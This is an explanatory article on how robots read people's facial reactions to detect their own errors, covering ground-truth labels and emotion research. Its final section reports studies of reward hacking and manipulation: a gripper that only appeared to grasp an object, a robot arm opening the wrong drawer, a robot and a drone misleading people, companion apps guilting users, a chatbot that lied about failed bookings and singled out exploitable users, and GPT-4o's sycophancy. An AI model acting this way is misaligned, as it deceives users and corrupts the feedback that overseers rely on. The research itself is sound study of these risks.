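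#### Conversations and instructions

Results from talking robots are more mixed. *Head and Shoulders*, by Trung, Giuliani and colleagues, tested a program that used only people's head and shoulder movements to detect a robot's errors. The robot, a Nao, gave people instructions for building with LEGO. The program could detect technical failures, but did worse when the robot broke a social norm or the person was new to the program. It reached an AUC of up to 0.66, according to *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025).

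Janssens and colleagues also describe more successful work by Kontogiorgos and colleagues, who used head movements, gaze and speech to detect failures in conversation while Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, helped someone with an assembly task. The curves Kontogiorgos and colleagues published look better than Trung's, though they did not give an exact AUC. Human observers spotted the robot's mistakes most reliably by noticing when the user was confused. After comparing this task with a negotiation, Kontogiorgos and colleagues suggested that nonverbal signs of emotion carry over better between situations, while what people say depends heavily on the task. A robot that relies on words may therefore work well on the task it was trained for but badly on a different one.

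#### The hospital trolley

The best recent score comes from *REPAIR-Bench* (Pioldi, Batra and colleagues, 2026), which used Batra and colleagues' recordings of people looking for items in a hospital trolley. Pioldi and colleagues trained a network to classify each three-second window, based on the person's face and head, as before or after the trolley finished a faulty response. On people outside the training data, the network had an AUC of 0.87 and a macro F1 of 0.80. It detected all 30 failures in the test, and its estimate of when the faulty response ended was typically off by about three seconds.

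The best network could often detect that something had gone wrong, but recognising the type of failure was much harder. Its macro F1 was 0.44 across the four types of failure and success. It identified successes well (F1 of 0.93), but its F1 was only 0.22 for cases where the trolley had failed to understand a request.

The detection network kept a summary of each person's earlier trials, including whether they had contained a failure. A simpler network without this memory had an AUC of 0.72. People react differently as failures accumulate, so memory could be useful to a real robot. But each person in the study was supposed to have four failures and one success, in random order. Every trial after the success would therefore be a failure, and a network with memory could learn this pattern without using any facial data.

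Elapsed time is another possible shortcut. Each recording contains a request, one response and the person's reaction, so later windows are more likely to come after a failure. Pioldi and colleagues also used data from the held-out people to decide when to stop training and which version to keep, which tends to inflate the score. Their other designs had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.77. The recordings probably contain useful information about failures, but I expect a trolley in daily use to score below 0.87.

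### Mistakes that people notice but don't show

Janssens and colleagues tested detection in conversations where the users themselves judged which of the robot's remarks were mistakes. Forty people each had six conversations with a Furhat robot about cooking recipes. The recordings are called the REPAIR corpus and are unrelated to REPAIR-Bench. The robot followed a script in which it sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or said something irrelevant. After replying to each remark, the person pressed a button to show whether it had seemed like a mistake or out of place. People marked 27% of the roughly 2,600 short exchanges as mistakes.

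The detection program first found the three moments in each exchange when the person's face moved most, and kept about a second of video around each. An existing vision model then turned the frames into numbers. Finally, a recurrent neural network, which processes frames in order and retains information from earlier ones, estimated whether the exchange contained a mistake. Janssens and colleagues tried several vision models and training methods, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. The best version had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

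To check whether the method was at fault, the researchers collected 139 short clips of people who looked either obviously confused or neutral from Tenor, a website for animated images. A network of the same design, trained on these clips, had an AUC of 0.78. Its accuracy was only 70%, the same as a program that always answered "confused" would have achieved, because 70% of the clips showed confusion. The AUC still shows that the network could tell confused faces from neutral ones when the expressions were clear.

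Janssens and colleagues then asked 17 people to do the same task as the program. Each watched the same 20 exchanges without sound, six of which the original user had marked as mistakes. On average, the raters were right 56% of the time, with individual scores from 35% to 70%. The best rater only matched the score that answering "no mistake" every time would have achieved. On average, the raters identified half of the mistakes but also saw mistakes in 41% of the other exchanges.

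The raters also agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was −0.012, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If the exchanges had contained subtle but recognisable signs of trouble, the raters should at least have tended to pick the same exchanges.

#### Why the faces revealed so little

Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often noticed a mistake but did not show it in a way that others could see. The best evidence for this is the raters' scores, because the raters watched the full exchanges and still could not find the mistakes. The program's failure is weaker evidence, because the program might have selected the wrong moments to analyze. In a sample of recordings, its method found only 30 of the 49 moments that the researchers had marked by hand.

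Twenty exchanges are a small sample, though, and the raters could not hear anything. Someone who keeps a neutral face may still hesitate, sound puzzled or ask the robot to repeat itself. Kontogiorgos and colleagues used speech as well as movement, which may partly explain their better results. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt detection from silent video in this kind of conversation, but it does not show how much sound would have helped.

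The button may also have made people less expressive. They had an easy way to report each mistake, and the robot never responded to their faces, so they had little reason to frown at it. They probably also expected mistakes, and nothing depended on the recipes. Researchers could test the button's effect by giving it to half the participants and asking the others to mark the mistakes on a recording afterwards.

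The type of mistake probably also matters. A falling box is sudden and obvious, while too much detail about a recipe may be only slightly tedious. People at the hallway coffee robot visibly reacted to nearly all of its errors, many of which they could see happening. This may explain why scores were low in conversation and high with robot arms. People's faces can help a robot notice that it has dropped something, but it may have to ask them whether an explanation was clear.

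### False alarms when errors are rare

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that 5% of moments contain an error. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of the errors, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent in 90% of the moments without one. In 1,000 moments:

- 50 contain an error, and the detector catches 40 of them.
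- 950 do not, and the detector raises a false alarm in 95 of them.

It raises 135 alarms, and 95 of them, or about 70%, are wrong. In general, if p is the share of moments that contain an error, the share of alarms that are wrong is

(1 − specificity)(1 − p) / [(1 − specificity)(1 − p) + sensitivity × p].

If errors occur in only 1% of moments, 93% of the detector's alarms are false, compared with 11% in a test where half the moments contain errors. A detector can therefore seem reliable in an experiment with many staged errors but become a nuisance on a robot that usually works.

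This imaginary detector is also better than the real ones described here. If its scores for errors and for ordinary moments follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the hospital trolley and 0.59 for departures from the design in the 2025 competition.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot makes errors. Stiber and colleagues recorded about a minute of video per person, during which their robot arm made one error, so 0.61 false alarms per person meant that most alarms were correct. At the same rate of false alarms, an arm that made one error an hour would raise more than 30 false alarms for each error. People would probably react less to the arm's ordinary movements once they were used to it, but they might react less to its errors too.

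Requiring two alarms in a row would help if successive moments were independent. The imaginary detector would then catch 64% of errors and raise a false alarm in only 1% of ordinary moments, so 23% of its alarms would be wrong. But someone who laughs at a friend's joke may keep laughing for several seconds, which could set off several false alarms in a row. If a second alarm follows 70% of false alarms and 90% of correct ones, the detector catches 72% of errors, but 65% of its alarms are still wrong.

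Information about the robot's own actions can remove some false alarms that more video of the face cannot. For example, Stiber and colleagues' later bench-building robot ignored reactions when its arm had not moved in the last few seconds. How much the remaining false alarms matter depends on how the robot responds. If each moment lasts three seconds, the imaginary detector raises a false alarm about every 32 seconds. A robot that slowed down slightly each time might still be useful, but few people would tolerate one that stopped to ask what was wrong.

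## What a reaction means and what it is checked against

The hospital trolley's detector had a high AUC because its output matched the labels on the recordings well. Researchers call such labels the ground truth, but someone has to choose them. If they mark something other than what the robot needs to detect, a program can match them perfectly and still give the robot the wrong information.

### Consistent readings and correct ones

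A reading is reliable if it is the same each time under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose a program analyzes video of someone threading a needle. The person lowers their brows to concentrate, and the program outputs "angry" for 98 of 100 frames. It does the same the next day. The program is reliable, but the person was never angry, so its output is not a valid measure of anger.

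Human judges can also be reliable without being valid. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.94) about the expressions in *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of computer-generated faces with and without expressions of pain. Their labels are a good guide to how the faces look, but the faces don't belong to real people, so the labels can't show whether a real person with such a face is in pain.

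*WELD* (2025) describes a similar problem in a real workplace, where a program read employees' faces for 30 months. The program agreed with two trained raters on 88% of a sample of 1,000 frames. Yet the average probability it assigned to anger was 19%, which *WELD* calls inflated. Some of the employees may have been concentrating rather than angry.

Reliability limits validity. If two readings of the same moments have independent errors and correlate with each other at ρ, neither can be expected to correlate with the truth at more than √ρ. With ρ = 0.49, the limit is 0.7. The people who watched silent clips for Janssens and colleagues agreed with each other no more than expected by chance, so their judgements could hardly have been valid.

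A reading can also be valid for one claim and invalid for another. "The lip corners moved up" is a claim about muscles, "this person is pleased" is a claim about a feeling, and "this person is pleased with the robot" adds a claim about the cause of that feeling. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs matched expert coders on over 90% of facial movements in well-lit, posed, front-facing photographs. In a 2017 competition with everyday images, accuracy was below 83% and F1 was below 0.65. Newer programs are probably better, but even a perfect record of muscle movements would not show whether the person is pleased, or whether the robot is the reason.

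### Five kinds of ground truth

Suppose the cup robot hands over a cup too fast and the person smiles politely. Researchers could label that moment in at least five ways:

| Ground truth | Possible label | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The event | "Error", because the researchers planned a hasty handover | What happened, or what the researchers staged |
| Outside annotators | "Pleased" | How the reaction looks to other people |
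| The person's own report | "Slightly annoyed" | What the person noticed and is willing to say |
| Money at stake | "No loss", because the cup arrived | How the outcome affected the person's pay |
| Later behaviour | "Dissatisfied", because they fetch their own cup next time | What the person went on to do |

Each label can be correct about what it measures, so a program could score well against one and badly against another.

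#### The event

Labelling by the event takes little effort and suits a robot that only needs to know whether it made an error. It fails when people don't notice the event or don't mind it. In the bystander recordings that Parreira and colleagues used, everyone who watched a failure video got the label "failure", even if they saw nothing wrong. The label also covers the whole recording, about 15 seconds on average, including any time before the failure began. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) object more generally that using an event to stand for an emotion wrongly assumes everyone reacts to it in the same way.

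The competition's other dataset avoids this by using the viewer's prediction of how the video would end as the label. But if a viewer wrongly expects a safe movement to end badly, "badly" is still the correct label. A program that matched these labels perfectly would identify what people expect, and the robot would still need to determine whether they were right.

#### Outside annotators

Annotators can label recordings later, without interrupting anyone. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers often call a match with these labels "accuracy" when it is really agreement.

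*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) suggests that how well a model appears to read emotions can depend on whose description it is checked against. Online annotators described the emotions of people who were making a bird feeder while a robot fetched the materials. A vision–language model that could see the whole scene also described their emotions. Its descriptions were closer in meaning to the annotators' than the output of an older program, which classified the face and listed nearby objects (average similarity of 0.86 against 0.77, where 1 is the maximum). But they matched the participants' own reports less well, at 0.69. The reports may also differ in style from the annotators' descriptions, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.69 is only suggestive.

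The model's apparent advantage over the older program is also uncertain. When Hong and colleagues had the model choose one of seven emotions, its answers were not significantly closer to the annotators' descriptions than the older program's were (0.81 against 0.80). On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the older program made focused people sound 0.43 more negative than the annotators had, while the model made them sound 0.58 more positive.

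#### The person's own report

The most direct evidence of whether someone was uncomfortable is what they say. But people may not have noticed their own reaction, may not find words for it, or may be too polite to complain. A rating at the end also depends on memory, and pressing a button during the task may change how people react. Even so, onlookers' judgments are a poor substitute for self-reports. In customer-service conversations, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found little agreement between people's reports and annotators' labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

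#### Money at stake

Cui and colleagues paid participants according to a taxi's earnings, which gave them a known reason to care about each event. We therefore know what participants stood to gain or lose, but not how much it mattered to them. Someone may laugh at a crash because they find it funny, even though it costs them $5. Payment also can't be used to measure comfort, because fining people when the gripper comes close creates a new preference instead of measuring the one they had.

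#### Later behaviour

A person's next action can be a good test of whether their reaction mattered. A frown that predicts when someone will switch the robot off is useful whatever the person felt. In *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, Adams and Weisbuch (2026) argue that psychologists have rarely tested such predictions. For example, it is largely unknown how well an angry face predicts aggression.

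Behaviour also has many causes. People may go back to a coffee robot they dislike because it serves the only coffee in the building, and someone who never returns may have changed jobs.

#### Choosing between them

Barrett and colleagues found no pattern of heart, skin or brain activity that consistently identifies an emotion across studies. For example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry.

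The right ground truth depends on what the robot has to decide. A robot arm that should stop after dropping something needs labels for drops, and a robot that chooses how close to come needs people's own reports. Collecting both kinds of label helps, because their disagreements show where a program trained on only one would go wrong. But researchers shouldn't test a program only on the moments where both labels agree, because those are probably the easiest and the score would be too high.

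### Can a face show what someone feels?

Much of the software that names emotions relies on basic-emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made influential. In this theory, anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical facial expression. Its supporters accept that these expressions vary and that an angry person may not scowl. According to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, they attribute the variation to factors such as cultural accents, deliberate control and display rules, which are social norms about when to show an emotion.

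Barrett and colleagues asked whether one can reliably infer an emotion from a face. For a scowl to reveal anger, people must scowl often when angry and rarely when not, across situations and cultures. In 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the expected expression appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes. Most studies did not report how often it appeared without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but not consistently enough for a scowl to identify anger.

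*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reached a similar conclusion. On average, the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial expressions. The intensity of the emotion and the expression correlated at 0.30. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) interprets the same figures as a substantial association, larger than 76% of the associations that earlier meta-analyses had reported in personality and social psychology.

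Both sides can be right. Suppose someone is annoyed 5% of the time, and scowls in 23% of annoyed moments and 5% of other moments. A scowl then raises the probability that they are annoyed from 5% to

(0.23 × 0.05) / (0.23 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 19%.

That is nearly four times as high, a strong effect for psychology. But about four in five scowls would have a cause other than annoyance, and a robot that looked only for scowls would miss 77% of the moments when someone was annoyed.

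#### Regularities across cultures

Cowen and colleagues looked for patterns in many more expressions and people, applying machine learning to real-life behaviour instead of relying on surveys (described in Bownds, 2020, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*). But people may make the same face in the same situation without feeling the same thing. For example, wedding guests tend to smile whether or not they are happy.

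Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate facial expressions from photographs and rate what the expressions conveyed. Using a neural network, they identified 28 dimensions of expression, 21 of which had similar meanings across the countries. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software. The experiment is good evidence that people largely agree about what expressions convey, but because participants copied the expressions, it doesn't show what people feel when they make them spontaneously.

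*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* addresses that question more directly by comparing 45,231 videos of people's reactions with their own reports of what they experienced. Facial movements distinguished at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, but individuals differed very widely. A pattern that is clear across thousands of videos may therefore be of little use to a robot watching one person.

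#### Expressions as social tools

Other psychologists think that expressions serve mainly to influence people. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* draws on an argument from research into animal signals, that an animal would not survive for long if it kept signalling to its own disadvantage. On this view, a smile is more a social act, such as an offer of friendship, than an involuntary sign of happiness.

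Some of the best evidence comes from studies that changed or observed the audience. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* describes an experiment in which people smelled odours while a camera secretly filmed them. They showed fewer expressions when nobody was watching, although they judged the strong odours much the same. Barrett and colleagues cite two studies of winning judo fighters that looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips and supposedly shows real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. Whether fighters were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

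If people use expressions this way, someone's reaction to a robot will depend partly on whether they treat it as an audience. A robot with a face and a voice may get more smiles than a bare arm that does the same job equally well.

Recent work suggests that an expression can both reflect feeling and influence others. Dawel and colleagues describe most expressions as a mixture of involuntary movement and voluntary control. They also found that about two-thirds of face-perception studies from 2000 to 2020 used photographs from four collections, most of them posed, so the field knows less about everyday faces than the number of studies would lead one to expect. *More than just smiling*, from September 2026, distinguishes signals, which evolved to communicate, from signs, which are by-products of doing something else, though a single expression can contain both.

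Psychologists still disagree about why expressions exist and how strongly, on average, they are linked to emotions. But none of their findings would justify a robot in treating one scowl as proof of anger.

### Predicting an error or a reward directly

A robot often doesn't need to name an emotion. The network of Cui and colleagues, for example, only needed people's faces to differ, on average, between gains and losses. It didn't have to classify a smile as happiness, embarrassment or relief. This avoids the dispute about whether an emotion such as anger has a typical expression.

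An estimate of what a reaction means in one setting may not hold in another. Suppose frowns are four times as likely after an error as after a success in the laboratory, but only 1.2 times as likely in a busy kitchen, where people also frown at recipes. If errors and successes are equally common, a frown means an 80% chance of an error in the laboratory and a 55% chance in the kitchen. A robot that used the laboratory estimate in the kitchen would greatly overestimate the chance of an error, even if it inferred no emotion from the frown.

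An audience can still change how people react. If people smile to be polite to a robot that seems to be watching, a mapping trained on people who were alone when they watched a screen may misread them. Predicting a reward directly does not correct poor labels either. A network trained on staged errors learns to predict those, and it would take separate evidence to show that the people in the recordings minded the errors.

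### Differences between people and over time

#### Smiling when frustrated

People often smiled at the hallway coffee robot's errors, but an experiment by Hoque, McDuff and Picard suggests that such smiles don't always mean amusement. When people acted out frustration, they didn't smile in 90% of the performances, but 90% of them smiled while using a frustrating online form, even though they reported being frustrated. A program that learned from the acted reactions would misread most of the real ones.

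A program could still tell frustrated smiles from delighted ones with 92% accuracy by analysing how the smiles rose and faded. Human judges did worse than chance on the frustrated smiles, so a program trained on outside annotators' labels would have learned to misclassify them.

#### Culture

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that spontaneous expressions were largely similar across cultures, while posed ones varied more. Even spontaneous expressions can depend on the setting. In one of the studies, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students covered their negative feelings with smiles and the Americans did not. The study was small and nationality is a crude measure of culture, so a robot should not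 assume that a Japanese user's smile hides negative feelings. But the study does show that the presence of a particular person can change what a smile means.

#### Disability and illness

People with Möbius syndrome, a congenital facial paralysis, feel emotions but can't show them on their faces, as *From seeing to showing* explains. In schizophrenia, expressions may be flattened or may not match the situation. *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* notes that autism and Parkinson's disease can also involve unusual facial expression. A robot trained mostly on other people might take a still face to mean that all is well. That would be a serious fault in a rehabilitation or care robot, which is likely to meet many such users.

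#### Age

Studies of babies show how easily adults can read too much into a face. In an early experiment, researchers gave babies a biscuit, took it away, and interpreted their scowls as anger. According to Barrett and colleagues, the team later concluded that such movements show distress more generally. Gallant and colleagues describe a study of 11-month-olds that found no clear relationship between emotions and particular expressions. Results from adults may therefore not apply to a robot for small children, who also can't reliably say what they felt.

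#### Covered faces

A surgical mask hides the lip corners, which distinguish a smile from a pout, but leaves the brows visible. A robot in a hospital would lose much of the evidence for a smile but keep most of the evidence for a frown, so it might conclude that the staff were unhappier than they were. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* also shows how much validity can vary between groups. The software's estimate of how positive people felt correlated with their own reports at 0.87 in one group and 0.46 in another. Its estimate of their arousal did not correlate significantly with their reports in either group.

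#### Fading novelty

Reactions also change as people get used to a robot. The children whose Tega robot did not learn looked less cheerful in the last session than in the first. They may have grown bored with the robot or the game, or they may have still liked it but stopped smiling because it was familiar. Measuring only valence could not distinguish between these explanations.

### What helps

#### Personal calibration

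The simplest correction subtracts a person's usual reading, so that someone with naturally lowered brows doesn't seem annoyed all the time. This removes a constant error, but it can't show what a change in that person's face means.

Suppose Ana smiles after 60% of the robot's errors and 30% of its successes, while Ben smiles after 20% of errors and 60% of successes. Ana's smile doubles the odds that the robot has made an error, while Ben's cuts them to a third. To learn this, the robot needs examples of errors and successes from each of them. Estimating Ana's 60% with a standard error of ten percentage points takes

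0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² = 24 errors.

A robot that makes one error a day would need more than three weeks, and her reactions might change in the meantime. It makes sense to start from an average for many people, adjust it gradually, and give old examples less weight.

#### Several channels

Combining facial expression with voice, posture and the robot's own record of the task helps most when these sources fail for different reasons. Someone with facial paralysis may still sound annoyed, and the record can show that a frown began before the robot moved, so the movement didn't cause it. But a polite person may control both their face and their voice, making both misleading in the same way.

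More context can also make a robot more pleasant without making its readings more valid. In a second experiment by Hong and colleagues, a delivery robot stopped too far away and then apologised. Forty people tried a version with a fixed apology and one that adapted it to the model's label for their emotion, and they preferred the adaptive version. They may have liked a less scripted apology even if the robot had misread their emotions. Comparing the adaptive version with one whose apologies were equally varied but did not depend on people's faces would help settle this.

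#### Stating uncertainty

A program can pass on several possible emotions instead of choosing one, such as a 60% chance that someone is concentrating and a 40% chance that they are annoyed. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) recommends that robots acknowledge alternative interpretations in this way. It found that some of a model's "errors" matched a label that another annotator had given. This was true of 8% of the 538 errors on clips labelled as anger, compared with 3% when the researchers shuffled the answers.

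*When Models Disagree with the Majority* also recommends reporting accuracy separately for clips where annotators agreed and clips where they didn't. But disagreement among annotators measures how ambiguous a face looks, not how uncertain the robot should be about what the person feels. Annotators can all make the same mistake, as the human judges of frustrated smiles mostly did.

#### Abstaining

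A robot can decline to act on a reading when its confidence is too low, as the greeter robot did. This prevents some mistakes, but not confident ones. A program that has learned that smiles mean success may read a frustrated smile as success with 95% confidence.

Abstaining can also leave some people worse off. If a program gives no answer for 10% of one patient's reactions and 80% of another's, perhaps because the second has Parkinson's disease, the robot will fail to respond to most of the second patient's discomfort. When the program gives no answer, the robot should act cautiously, for example by moving slowly and keeping its distance, rather than continue as if nothing were wrong. It should also offer the second patient another way to respond.

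#### Asking

Janssens and colleagues suggest designing conversations to draw out feedback, since people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. When the robot needs to know what someone wants, asking them directly works best because the answer doesn't depend on an onlooker's guess. But answers have the weaknesses of any self-report, and too many questions annoy people.

The robot should also sometimes ask at random when everything seems fine. If it asks only when someone looks unhappy, it will learn about its false alarms but not about the unhappiness it missed. Suppose it asks after 20 handovers that looked fine, and people say they were uncomfortable in four of them. The robot is then missing discomfort in roughly a fifth of the handovers that look fine, though with only 20 answers the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 44%.

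The wording of the question matters too. Someone who dislikes telling a robot that it is wrong, as one user of the bench-building robot did, might answer "yes" to "Was that all right?" out of politeness. Asking "Should I hold the cup nearer or further away next time?" lets them correct the robot without criticising it.

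## When the robot can change the reactions it is scored on

A robot that asks people what they want can affect how they answer. Someone who has just laughed at the robot's joke may say the handover was fine when they would otherwise have complained. Facial and vocal reactions have the same weakness, because the robot's own behaviour causes many of them.

The worry about robots scored on reactions rests on three premises:

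1. Engineers train the robot to increase a measured reaction.
2. Some of the robot's possible actions improve the measurement without serving the person.
3. Training finds such actions if they are available and cheap.

If all three hold, the robot will learn to get good reactions in ways that don't help anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking: raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. The cup robot might tilt its lamp so that the camera mistakes a squint for a smile. It might cause a real smile that has nothing to do with the handover, or gradually change what the person wants so that they are easier to please.

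### How far the premises hold

Some research robots, including Reeti and Tega, already learn from measured reactions. Akalin and Loutfi describe a study in which Reeti told stories and its reward was the change in the listener's engagement, estimated from body movements.

Lindsey, a tour guide robot in a museum in Lincoln, England, learned this way from ordinary visitors. At first, visitors completed only about 18% of its tours. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) then rewarded Lindsey after each action with an engagement score between 0 and 1, which a neural network estimated from the robot's camera images. After a couple of months, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour and were 30% more likely to finish.

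The score was always positive, so every extra action added to the total. An action with low engagement earned a sixth of a point on average, and one with high engagement earned five-sixths, so six low-engagement actions typically added more to the total than one high-engagement action. The learning robot also decided whether to describe an exhibit in more detail, whereas the earlier version had let the visitor choose. Del Duchetto and Hanheide wanted longer tours and noted that the reward favoured them. Visitors may have wanted longer tours too, but we can't tell from the number of exhibits they saw.

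Companion chatbots illustrate the second premise. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how several apps responded when users said goodbye. Nearly half of the replies used tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, showed no sign of these tactics, so makers can avoid them. An audit of replies can't show whether training produced the tactics or someone wrote them in.

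A physical body may make the same tactics more effective. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people often respond more positively to a robot than to the same character on a screen. In healthcare, people have followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's. Results on trust are mixed, and comparisons with a virtual robot and with a smart speaker showed no significant difference.

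The third premise depends on how training works. In a common form of it, an engineer rewards the robot but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a known result about this kind of training, which in simplified form is:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(k × its score)

The number k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 20% of a robot's handovers are careful and score 0.9 for the person's reaction. Another 15% are clumsy but followed by a joke and score 0.8, and the remaining 65% are just clumsy and score 0.2. With k = 2, careful handovers rise to 41% and clumsy ones with a joke rise to 25%. Clumsy handovers with a joke become more common even though they score lower than careful ones, because they mostly replace handovers that score lower still. An engineer who counted only careful handovers would see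 the improvement but miss this increase.

### Objections

Slow learning may protect people from manipulation by today's robots, but only while each robot learns alone from one person. A robot that can barely tell whether puns get better reactions than riddles is unlikely to discover a subtle way of manipulating someone. Simulation or pooled data could remove that protection. Luo and colleagues used 5,040 simulated attempts in each training run and then moved the result to a real arm, and a manufacturer could pool reactions from thousands of homes.

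People may also notice that a robot is influencing them and stop responding. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that within 12 interactions, people learned to disregard robots that used earlier methods of influence. The researchers then had 11 people carry blocks across a room while a drone kept crossing their path. The drone was rewarded mainly for speed, so it did better when people let it go first. One version of the drone assumed that people would always respond to it the same way. The other got an extra reward for keeping people unsure of its aims, so it sometimes gave way early and sometimes late. Over 25 crossings, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up to let people pass.

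People do adapt, but a robot that plans for this can keep influencing them. Their annoyance also discourages this only if it lowers the robot's score. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who thought a chatbot was flattering them stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. If such people also stop giving ratings, the remaining ratings come from those who didn't notice the flattery or didn't mind it.

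Designers can limit what the robot can do. Lindsey chose from 11 actions and could not flatter visitors or take them to the same exhibit twice. Such limits are good protection when a robot has a short list of actions, but they are much harder to apply when it uses a language model to produce open-ended speech.

Even harmless actions can mislead. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, calculated what happens when a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Both get 1 point for each plate on the table. Carrying u plates in a round costs the robot 0.2u² and the person 0.25u². If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot carries two plates each time:

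- robot: 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4
- person: 4

If the person doesn't know the costs and trusts the robot to act straightforwardly, the robot does better by bringing a single plate and then stopping. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and brings two:

- robot: 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8
- person: 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2

The table ends up with one fewer plate. Misleading the person was the best plan under the robot's reward, though nobody programmed it to mislead. That reward did not include the person's reactions, so the example supports only the general point that a robot can gain by exploiting how people interpret it.

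### A simulated gripper and a real drawer

No published experiment appears to show a physical robot learning from people's reactions and then getting better reactions in ways that leave those people worse off. The closest results involve either a human judge or a physical robot, but not both.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements. A person watched two short clips and picked the better one. A program then estimated a reward function that would explain the person's choices, and the robot trained on it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The robot had learned to fool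 a person, although the judgements it trained on were explicit feedback, not reactions. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

Luo and colleagues found a related problem on a physical arm, with a neural network as the judge. The network, Robometer, watches eight frames of video and estimates whether the robot has followed an instruction, here to open the middle drawer. The robot trained in simulation. The team then ran 120 trials of each version on a real arm:

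| What the robot trained on | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Whether the right drawer had opened | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's score nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures while success also rose, as in the joke example. Robometer had seemed accurate before training, with an AUC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures in simulation. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved little, and its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54.

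A smile detector could have the same weakness. It might easily tell pleased people from annoyed ones in a test but be unable to tell people pleased with the handover from people amused by a joke.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Most tests of what happens when a system trains on its own users' approval have used text chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Another language model simulated its users and rated its replies good or bad. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

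In one setting, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. The team then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

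In another setting, users described harmful habits they were tempted by, and only 2% would reward the chatbot for encouraging those habits. The chatbot learned to recognise that 2% from clues about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training data did not help much, even when they made up 75% of it.

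The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify a small group of users who give exploitable feedback. It does not show how often real people would give such feedback, because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to do so. Identifying these people would be easier for a household robot, which meets the same few people every day and can recognise them.

A milder version of the problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together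 weakened the main reward signal, which had limited over-agreeable behaviour. Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

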